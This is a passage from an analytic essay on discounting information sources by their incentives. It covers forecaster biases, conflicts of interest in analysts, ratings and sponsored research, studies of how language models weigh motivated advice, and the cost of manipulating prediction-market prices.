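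The independent forecasters also made the largest errors, so they may have been less skilled rather than more eager for publicity. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, give a better reason to blame incentives. They found that professional forecasters in surveys overreact to private information and underreact to public information. That bias disappeared in forecasts made without strategic incentives.

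Reputation can have the opposite effect and pull a forecaster toward the consensus, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose everyone expects 2% growth, but a forecaster's own research points to 4%. If her research is as reliable as the common view, her honest forecast is 3%, halfway between them. Clients who trust her can work out that her research pointed to 4%, and they will later judge her by how close that was to actual growth. Since she expects 3% growth, she would look better informed if they thought her research had pointed to 3%. She therefore forecasts 2.5%, which would be the honest forecast if it had.

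Clients who understand this will stop taking her figure at face value. In the stable outcome, she can communicate only a rough range, like the roofer. Her forecast no longer leans toward the consensus, but it is less precise than an honest one, even though she wants only to be known as a good forecaster.

An assistant can't infer from a forecaster's concern for her public standing whether her forecasts lean toward the consensus or away from it, but her career stage may offer a clue. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that young stock analysts made fewer bold forecasts than older ones and were more likely to leave the profession after making them. Lamont found that economic forecasters also became more willing to depart from the consensus as they gained experience.

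Political loyalty can give many forecasters the same bias, which averaging their forecasts doesn't remove. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) used donations, voter registrations and work histories to identify the party of 122 of the more than 300 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey. Under Republican presidents, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democrats did, and their forecasts became less accurate. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made nearly identical forecasts.

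The partisan gap appeared only in growth forecasts. Kay and his colleagues argue that growth data is noisy, so forecasters rely on what they already believe, including about the effects of tax cuts. Suppose Republican economists initially expect growth to be one percentage point higher than Democrats do. If both groups give the data a weight of 65%, a gap of 0.35 points remains. If the data is reliable enough to justify a weight of 95%, the gap shrinks to 0.05 points.

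A rule based on incentives would probably have missed this bias, because these economists have what Lakdawala calls "strong financial incentives for accuracy". They seem to believe what they say, unlike the ordinary partisans who changed their survey answers for a small payment.

Crane and Strumpf contrast the partisan economists with Kalshi's traders, citing the accuracy of Kalshi's market prices on inflation and unemployment. But Kay and his colleagues found no partisan gap in economists' forecasts of either, so the comparison doesn't show that having money at stake removes political bias. Comparing growth forecasts would be a better test.

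### Stock analysts

Stock analysts have both a stake in accuracy and a conflict of interest. Investors value analysts who understand companies, but a gloomy forecast can cost their brokerage trading commissions and the fees companies pay it to sell new shares.

*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) measured how much accuracy and optimism mattered for analysts' careers. It tracked moves to more or less prestigious firms among about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. Among equally accurate analysts, those who issued many forecasts above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

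Accuracy mattered less to an analyst's career, and optimism mattered more, when she covered a company whose shares her employer had helped sell. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Hong and Kubik describe how Merrill Lynch replaced Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models and wouldn't accept the numbers that technology companies gave him, with Henry Blodget, a former reporter who followed the companies' optimistic projections. After the stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill Lynch assigned him to cover Microsoft, a highly coveted job.

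Hong and Kubik observed analysts' job moves rather than their pay, and brokerages may have promoted optimists for other reasons, such as being charming to clients. But optimism helped analysts' careers more when they covered companies that were also the brokerage's customers, which is hard to explain without a conflict of interest.

How far ahead an analyst is forecasting also matters. Agrawal and Chen (2012) had data on how much each analyst's employer earned from investment banking, brokerage and other business. These conflicts of interest didn't seem to affect the accuracy or bias of quarterly earnings forecasts, but forecasts of long-term growth were more optimistic where brokerage was a larger part of the employer's business. They conclude that reputation keeps analysts honest about short-term earnings, which investors can soon check. An assistant can therefore use an analyst's forecast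 for next quarter with little correction and discount her five-year forecast much more.

### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two best-known American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

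*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change, because the study compared both agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

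The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. This is some of the best evidence that a conflict of interest changes what a source reports, because only the agency's customers changed.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), which studied the same changes, found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that companies share more information with an agency they have hired. Both findings can be right, because ratings can be slightly too high on average and still separate safe bonds from risky ones more accurately. An assistant that knows the size of the bias can correct for it and keep the extra information.

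Rating agencies that charge investors also face conflicts of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond may want it rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes evidence that clients' positions biased ratings at an agency they paid. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at spotting a bad rating.

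### Sponsored research

Companies also pay for research on their own products. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favorable results 27% more often than other studies and favorable conclusions 34% more often. The gap may be larger in nutrition, where one analysis found that studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry funding to reach a favorable rather than an unfavorable conclusion (cited in Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*).

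An assistant can't correct for sponsorship using these gaps alone, because they don't show why the gaps exist. Suppose half of all drugs in independent studies work, and a study reaches a favorable conclusion for 90% of drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. Then 60% of independent studies are favorable, and a gap of 34% implies that about 80% of company studies are. There are two simple ways to get that 80%:

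| Explanation | Drugs that work | Favorable if the drug works | Favorable if it doesn't | Chance that it works after a favorable study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent study, for comparison | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Companies shade their conclusions | 50% | 95% | 65% | 59% |
| Companies test better drugs | 83% | 90% | 30% | 94% |

If companies shade their conclusions, the assistant should trust a favorable company study less than an independent one. If they mostly pay for studies of promising drugs, their funding should make it more confident in the drug. Both probably happen. It is more useful to compare two accounts of the same trials, such as the drug regulator's records of antidepressant trials and the journal articles about them, because the quality of the drugs can't explain the difference.

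Industry ties are also common in research on language technology. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers and found that 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, rising to more than a third in 2024. They count any such affiliation as a conflict of interest but don't claim that it made the papers wrong. The field's main association doesn't require authors to declare conflicts, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission process. Without such declarations, an assistant has to infer a paper's conflicts from the affiliations listed under its title.

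### AI company leaders and superforecasters

Recent forecasts of AI progress are the strongest case against discounting sources for their interests. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies, who gain when investors expect rapid progress, were only slightly too optimistic.

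Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

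The strong form of the proposal would have ranked company leaders near the bottom, so the assistant would have relied on forecasts that were much too slow. Weighting by track record would also have failed if the assistant had used the superforecasters' geopolitical records. The weak form would have correctly treated the leaders as too optimistic, but it doesn't specify how far to correct them. Todd suggests that what they predicted would take six months took between six and 18. A reader who extended their timelines by that much would have done far better than one who ignored them.

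Better information explains part of the leaders' success. They see results from models that nobody outside has used, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones. Like the founder who predicted a million customers, they can also help make their forecasts come true.

But outsiders could have done well too. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts. By his estimate, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. He says he made many of his own early errors because he doubted whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Anyone could see that trend in published results, so some forecasters went wrong because they didn't use public information, not because they lacked private information.

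Luck may also have helped. Most of these questions depend on the overall speed of AI progress, so they are no more independent than the seven battleground states that Trump won. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look good whenever progress is rapid. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to start AI companies, so the leaders' optimism may have been sincere as well as profitable.

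The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were much more accurate than the ones Todd describes, perhaps because they were looking only a year ahead. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

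AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted four misses among five settled predictions. The misses included predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about what AI would do in 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, and five is a tiny sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss, just like one that comes true 30 years late, so its results don't contradict Todd's. When an assistant is asked when AI will be able to do something, the size of the error matters, so it should use the leaders' dates with a measured correction.

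### What commentators offer that a price doesn't

Tetlock objects to using his results to dismiss experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" of his book to think it justified ignoring experts on the consequences of Brexit. He told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are poor forecasters but very good at "posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options". A market can't do this, because someone has to think of a question before anyone can trade on it.

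A commentator can also give reasons. Suppose the Tampa columnist spent a week with the county's emergency planners and writes that the pumping station near the homeowner's street failed its last two inspections. The assistant can look up the inspections, and if the claim is correct, it doesn't matter much that the columnist wanted a dramatic story. The 24-cent contract covers the whole state, and a question about one street is too local for a prediction market, so the column may be the best source the homeowner has.

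Explanations also help when circumstances change. If a meteorologist writes that she expects a busy season because the Gulf is unusually warm, the assistant can lower its estimate if the water cools. If it has only a market price, it has to wait for traders to react, which may take days when few people are trading.

Some commentators give numbers that anyone can score. Todd published forecasts with dates and percentages, then reported that two had fallen outside his stated ranges, both of them much too slow. An assistant can use that record without guessing how much his interest in the subject affects his judgment. The assistant has much less to check when a columnist writes only that disaster is "almost certain".

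Other questions have no outcome that could settle them. The county might ask residents whether to spend $50 million on a seawall or on helping people move inland. The choice depends on flood forecasts and also on how much residents value staying in their neighborhood, and no trader can make money by being right about the latter. An assistant should present the best arguments on each side and mention if one of the writers owns land behind the proposed wall.

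## How current language models treat sources and motives

An assistant can warn residents that a columnist owns land behind the proposed seawall only if it notices that fact and connects it to her argument. The third premise of the argument for weighting by incentives is that assistants can do this. Researchers have mostly tested this ability with payments that the text states outright, which is the easiest case.

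### Advice from people with something to gain

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct tests. In the first, two players look at images of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the two counts. The correct answer is the same for both players, but the first player's images are easier to judge. The second player guesses, sees a number from the first player, and may then revise the guess. That number is either advice the first player chose to send or the first player's real answer, which the second player has "spied". In some rounds the players share the reward. In others they compete for it, which gives the first player a reason to mislead.

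Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses less toward another player's advice than toward answers they spied on. They also moved more when the players shared the reward. Telling the models to reason step by step made them move further toward both advice and spied answers. In three of four cases, they then moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number, while people moved about 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers.

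The second test used short invented scenarios in finance, real estate and medicine. In each, someone recommends an option and gets a stated payment for doing so. The researchers varied the relationship, from stranger to lover, and the size of the payment. They compared the models' reactions with a formula from psychology for how far a rational listener should trust a motivated speaker. The formula assumes that the speaker cares about a mixture of two outcomes:

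joint reward = λ × listener's outcome + (1 − λ) × speaker's outcome

The speaker's benevolence, λ, is 1 if she cares only about the listener and 0 if she cares only about herself. The higher the joint reward from a recommendation, the more likely she is to make it. The listener then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the option's quality from the recommendation.

Suppose an adviser recommends a brand of storm shutters to the homeowner in Tampa. Buying them is worth 1 to her if they are good and −1 if they are bad, and a commission is worth 1 to the adviser. Let the chance of a recommendation be 1 / (1 + e^(−3J)), where J is the joint reward from a purchase and 3 is an arbitrary setting for how closely advisers follow their goals.

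| Adviser | Commission | Recommends good shutters | Recommends bad shutters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | No | 92% | 8% | 11 |
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | Yes | 95% | 14% | 6.7 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | No | 65% | 35% | 1.8 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | Yes | 95% | 86% | 1.1 |

If the homeowner starts out 50% confident that the shutters are good, a friend's recommendation raises her confidence to 92% without a commission and 87% with one. A stranger's recommendation raises it to 65% without a commission and 53% with one. So the same commission matters more when it goes to someone who doesn't care about her. The formula assumes that the adviser knows whether the shutters are good, so it accounts for motives but not competence.

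To apply the formula, Wu and colleagues asked each model to rate, in separate conversations, how benevolent each character was, how attractive each payment was, and how good the option seemed after the recommendation. They used the first two sets of ratings to predict the third. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions and the model's ratings rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship.

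| Model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Three smaller models scored between 0.29 and 0.61 against the formula. The reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than the leading models without that training. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was in an assistant's usual role of helping a user who had received one.

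A high correlation shows that a model is consistent, but the model can still be wrong. A model that wrongly rated a salesman as benevolent and then believed him would fit the formula well. Correlation also does not measure the size of a correction, so a model that discounted every paid speaker half as much as it should could still score close to 1.

### Real sponsorships

The third test replaced the invented scenarios with 300 randomly chosen sponsorship segments from YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B saw the video's title, the channel's name and description, and a transcript of the segment with the brand names removed. They rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the formula averaged about 0.06 and never exceeded 0.19.

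Part of this drop may come from the test. The speakers in the scenarios ranged from an unpaid lover to a stranger with a large payment, while all of these channels had a sponsor. When speakers differ less, correlations fall even if a model reasons the same way. The models could also have picked up signs that a channel knew its subject, which the formula ignores. But a model that tracked motives well should still have scored much higher than 0.06.

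The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The average correlation rose to about 0.18, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight of the 12 combinations. Prompts about bias or the norms of conversation helped less. The models could therefore take motives into account somewhat better than they did by default, but with a correlation of 0.18, the formula still explains only about 3% of the variation in their product ratings.

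Models also fitted the formula better on the shortest quarter of transcripts than on the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra material distracts models from the speaker's motives. This comparison is less reliable than the others because six of its 24 correlations are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real ratings almost never produce such values, so the fitting probably failed in those cases.

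All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and published tests of newer ones are rare. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, October 2026) reported that six newer models often followed bad advice from an adviser with a hidden aim, even though they generally rated such advice as harmful when asked to evaluate it. The models may therefore have less trouble recognizing bad advice than acting on that judgment.

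### Government first, individuals last

Most text that an assistant reads doesn't mention a payment, but it usually names a source, such as an agency or a newspaper, and models respond to the name. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models (ones that anyone can download) pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of a fictional person. They recorded the probability that a model gave each answer when neither table had a source, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured the change. If the probability of an answer rose from 50% to 65% when it came from a government agency and its rival came from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency was 15 percentage points.

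Both the sources and the facts were fictional, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about a particular newspaper. Eleven of the 13 models favored government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users, and the overall ranking put government agencies ahead of newspapers. Every model favored a table with any kind of source over one marked as having none. All of them also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. An individual's age, gender or academic title made only a small difference.

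This order ranks sources by institution rather than by stake. It is sensible for a birth date, because a civil registry keeps the records, but it would be a poor guide to economic growth, where government forecasts tend to be too optimistic. In the hurricane example, it would put the weather agency first, but it would also put the columnist's newspaper ahead of a trader who posted her own position on social media. Preferring accounts with more followers is even worse, because Tetlock found that more famous experts were less accurate.

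The experiment shows what the models rely on when they have only a name. They might have taken a stake into account if the experiment had included one.

Models' stated preferences between sources did not always match their behavior. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually showed the same preference the researchers had already measured, only stronger. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significantly in the opposite direction. A developer who wants to know how an assistant weights sources should therefore test how it answers questions instead of asking it about its preferences.

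### Repetition and the packaging of text

Models preferred institutional sources, but they could switch to a less credible source's claim when it appeared more than once. The repeats added no evidence, like the forty articles that copied one press release. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to reduce this bias toward repeated claims by up to 79%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences among sources.

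Search tools pass text to a language model in separate records, and the way a developer divides the text can change its influence on the model, even when nothing is repeated. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting a single source's words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging words from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

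These are large effects. A gain of 25 percentage points from 50% triples the odds, which is a weight of 1.1. For comparison, the weather agency's August revision, which contained new information about the hurricane season, had a weight of 1.4.

To check that the extra headings and labels weren't responsible, Liu and colleagues gave the model six slots in both versions and changed only how many of them held text. The effect stayed in the same direction for every model and dataset. But in a test on fictional products, where four differently written records all restated one marketing brief, the effect of grouping varied between models and sometimes reversed.

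The four models are much less capable than the assistants most people use, so the size of the effect may be different in those assistants. Liu and colleagues prove that if the same visible text could have come from different sets of origins, no model, however capable, can always group it correctly by origin from the text alone. Four enthusiastic reviews could come from four buyers or from one agency with four writers. To find out, an assistant needs other information, such as who owns the websites.

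### Judging the evidence itself

An assistant would need to consider an author's motives less if it could judge the evidence directly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this with biological hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a type of cancer cell. The researchers gave a model up to 16 results from related experiments and asked it for the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis.

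Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 ranked the supported one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%. Their probabilities were too low on average, partly because the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were supported, and it might be reasonable to assume fewer. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

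The models also overreacted to new results, and their starting point can't explain that. The researchers compared the weight a model gave each result with how much the result predicted. Suppose a model gives results twice the weight it should. If a result moves it from 50% to 80%, its odds rise from 1 to 4. With the correct weight, the odds would have risen only to 2, which is 67%.

Both models gave too much weight to broad summaries of gene activity and too little to experiments with different drugs that work the same way. Igoe and colleagues improved a smaller model's calibration by training it with a proper scoring rule. The evidence in their experiments had no authors with something to sell, so the errors came from misjudging evidence rather than people. An assistant that overreacts to a sound experiment will probably also overreact to a misleading one, even if it knows who paid for it.

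News reports cause a similar problem. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 yes-or-no forecasting questions, both without news and with up to ten news excerpts published before each question opened. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it answered yes with 65% confidence, which was wrong. The paper calls this "rumour overweighting".

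Averaged over the four models, the news raised the share of correct answers on finance from 47% to 59% but lowered it on entertainment from 63% to 49%. Over all six subjects, the share fell slightly, from 64% to 62%. The accuracy figures are safer to use than the study's Brier scores. For example, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news. If its probabilities had matched its answers, its Brier score could not have been worse than 0.34, but Karkar and Chopra report 0.40.

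The tariff example is a single case, and the models are now more than a year old. But it shows a mistake that considering the source's incentives might have prevented. Someone who predicts a dramatic tariff in a headline gets readers that day and usually faces no penalty if the tariff never comes.

### What models do with a market price

A market price is the one source with a stake behind it that researchers have often given to models. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that runs several copies of a model, each of which searches the news and makes a forecast. A further copy then investigates their disagreements. The researchers tested the system on 76 questions from prediction markets and compared it with the best system from an earlier study:

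| Forecaster | Saw the market price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | No | 0.116 |
| Best earlier system | Yes | 0.109 |
| Model without search | Yes | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster | No | 0.085 |
| AIA Forecaster | Yes | 0.075 |

The earlier system would have done better by repeating the price it had seen. If the prices were the true probabilities, moving each one by about 11 percentage points would worsen the score from 0.096 to 0.109. The AIA Forecaster also moved away from the price, but it had found useful information in the news.

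The AIA Forecaster's lead disappeared on a harder set of 1,610 forecasts, which covered 322 questions with more trading. Working without the market price, it scored 0.126, compared with the market's 0.111 (lower is better). Combining the two beat either one alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price didn't reflect. About 1.65% of its search results revealed information from after the forecast date, which may have improved its scores on past questions. It remained competitive with the market in a small live test, where such leaks were impossible.

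It makes sense for an assistant to start from the price in a heavily traded prediction market and move away from it only for a specific reason. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) supports this approach. It studied markets on whether executives will say a particular word when they discuss their company's results. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the price as a baseline to evaluate, mainly when the price was far from both 0 and 100 cents. Combining the price with the model's forecast also improved predictions.

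None of this shows that models rely on a market price because traders can lose money. A model could learn that market prices are usually accurate without taking incentives into account, and it would then treat a play-money price the same way as a real-money one. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to show models the same price and change only what the traders had at stake.

Alur and colleagues also asked a model to read several forecasts, judge their merits and give a final figure. The result was substantially less accurate than a simple average of the forecasts, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The homeowner in Tampa has three estimates between 20% and 30% and a columnist who calls disaster almost certain. An assistant with this weakness would move its answer too far toward the columnist's claim.

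### What the companies ask of their models

Developers' written guidance does little to settle these choices. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It asks Claude to use good judgment about search results and documents, with "appropriate skepticism" toward "low-quality or unreliable websites". But it says Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. The passage doesn't define what makes a website unreliable, which fits the document's general preference for judgment over fixed rules. The document also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

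OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company reorganized on October 29, 2026, around five values, including "honesty and transparency" and "human agency", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An earlier revision, dated August 18 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help if the homeowner asked which shutters to buy "since a major hurricane is certain this year". But a model that is honest about its uncertainty may still need a way to decide which of four sources to believe.

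Companies can also influence that decision by choosing what a model searches. According to Releasebot, OpenAI released healthcare versions of its models in November 2026 that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. Whoever selects the studies for such an index does much of the weighting in advance. If the index includes a drug company's journal articles but not the regulator's reviews of the same trials, the model would have to look elsewhere to find what the articles left out.

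### How reliably a model must identify motives

The studies support the third premise only in the easiest case. Models can usually take account of a payment when a short text states it, but they do so much less when they have to pick it out of ordinary material. Even in that material, the YouTube channels disclosed that they had sponsors. The experiments didn't test whether models search for funding that is harder to find, such as a lobbying group's, which might appear only in a tax filing.

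These studies also tested conflicts of interest, not a source's stake in being accurate. Discounting someone who earns a commission is a different skill from recognizing that an insurer will lose money if its estimate is too low, or that a trader plans to sell before the hurricane season ends. The strong form of the proposal depends on the second skill.

The house seller gives a rough idea of how good an assistant has to be. The assistant's Brier score was 0.210 with only her overall record, 0.197 when it also read her motive correctly, and 0.268 when it mistook the motive's direction. If an assistant gets the direction right with probability x and acts on its guess as though it were certain, its average score is

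0.197x + 0.268(1 − x)

This beats 0.210 only if x is above about 82%. If the assistant has no track record to use and would otherwise ignore her, scoring 0.250, it needs to be right only about 25% of the time. So a fairly unreliable reading of motives can still help with an unknown source, but it could easily do harm when the assistant could use a good track record instead.

Developers could make the task easier by having software look up who funds each source and put this in a short note next to the claim. The model's input would then be closer to the invented scenarios than to the YouTube transcripts. The note should include what the payment depends on, because "funded by an insurer" could describe either an estimate the insurer uses to set its own prices or a report it commissioned to argue for higher prices.

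## How sources would respond to being weighted this way

If many people used assistants that gave extra weight to authors with a stake in accuracy, it would become valuable to have such a stake or appear to have one. Today, a shutter company in Tampa has little reason to care about the 24-cent hurricane contract. If every assistant quoted that price to homeowners, the company might earn more by pushing it to 40 cents than it lost on the contracts. The argument's fourth premise is that such responses won't undo the benefit of weighting sources by their stakes.

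Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the general problem. People who know how a decision-maker uses data will distort it, and the data becomes less informative as decisions depend on it more. Frankel and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should commit in advance to underusing the data.

Suppose an assistant starts from a long-run average and moves a fraction w of the way toward whatever figure a source publishes. Sources shift their figures up or down to suit themselves, by amounts proportional to w, because they gain more by misleading an assistant that relies on them more. If the shifts at w = 1 vary as much as the truth does and are unrelated to it, the assistant's average squared error is

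(1 − w)² + w⁴

where 1 is the error from ignoring the figures altogether. Following them completely is just as bad. An assistant that keeps adjusting w to suit the figures it currently sees will settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Holding w at 0.59 would reduce the error to 0.29. But the figures would then look good enough to justify a w of 0.74, so the developer would have to resist raising it.

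### What it costs to get a price into the news

The closest evidence about manipulating assistants comes from journalists, who already quote prediction-market prices. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) linked 173.7 million trades to 6,990 news articles from 2024 and 2025. It found 44,976 sharp price moves, each of at least five percentage points and with unusually heavy trading in one direction. In the three days after such a move, journalists cited the market's odds at a rate about 33% higher than in the same market's ordinary weeks.

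This doesn't show that anyone manipulated a price, or even that journalists were reacting to one. If a candidate falls ill, for example, traders and reporters will both respond to the illness. The size of the price move also mattered much less than how prominent the market already was.

Ibrahim and Zaki then estimated how much trading usually accompanies a five-point move and divided it by the share of sharp moves that journalists cited within a week:

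| Markets | Trading per five-point move | Moves cited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | About $940,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | About $820,000 |

The ratio was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million in all five groups. Obscure markets are cheap to move, but someone would have to move about 180 of them to expect one citation. The ratio overstates what a manipulator would lose, because she can sell the contracts afterward.

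Assistants could be much cheaper to influence than newspapers, because an assistant with a live price feed might quote a market to anyone who asks, while a reporter first decides whether it is worth mentioning. If the assistant always quoted it, the citation rate would be 100%, and the ratio for the most prominent markets would fall from about $820,000 to $57,000. For an obscure question, the ratio would be about $5,000, although few people would ask it.

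### How long a false price lasts

A manipulated price misleads an assistant only if it lasts until someone asks, and older studies suggest that it usually won't. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined an attack on the TradeSports market for the 2004 American presidential election. A single trader's sales drove the price of a Bush contract from 54 to 10 in about three minutes, but a few minutes later the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. They also made random bets on the Iowa market in 2000, and prices typically recovered within hours.

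The attack on TradeSports may still have been a success for the trader. It cost about $20,000 and got wide press coverage, at a time when a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal cost $200,000.

Other traders can profit by correcting a manipulator. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, describe a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which traders anticipated manipulators' orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. In Hanson and Oprea's model, from *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), a manipulator can even make prices more accurate on average, because the chance to profit from her trades gives others a reason to become informed.

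In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found in a field experiment that false prices can last much longer. In 817 markets on Manifold, where traders could donate their winnings to charity, they randomly chose whether to bet the price up by five points, bet it down by five points or leave it alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered prices was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. In a second experiment, with 110 markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars, prices seemed to recover faster, but a gap remained throughout the six days of data.

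Differences in the size of the markets and of the price changes probably explain much of the disagreement. The Manifold markets had an average of 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets, while the TradeSports market drew more than $15 million. A 44-point drop without any news is also obviously suspicious, while a five-point rise looks as if a trader has learned something new.

So large distortions tend to be brief, but small ones can persist. Moving a price from 50% to 55% has a weight of 0.2, half that of the columnist's alarming article. A push that small probably wouldn't change whether the homeowner buys shutters, but it could be worth paying for in a close election. The older results may also understate the problem on today's exchanges. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that strictly limited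 how much each trader could bet.

### Stakes for show

An author can also seek an assistant's trust by displaying a bet of her own. Suppose the Tampa columnist privately puts the chance of a major hurricane at 18%, but would earn $5,000 in new subscriptions if assistants repeated her alarming forecast. She buys 1,000 contracts at 24 cents each and posts a screenshot. She loses six cents per contract on average, or $60, which is a cheap advertisement. The bet would deter her from exaggerating only if

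number of contracts × (price − her true belief) > her gain from being believed

With these figures, she would need more than 83,000 contracts, which would cost $20,000. Even that wouldn't deter her if she could secretly buy the opposite contract on another exchange for 76 cents. She would then receive a dollar for every dollar she spent, whatever the weather.

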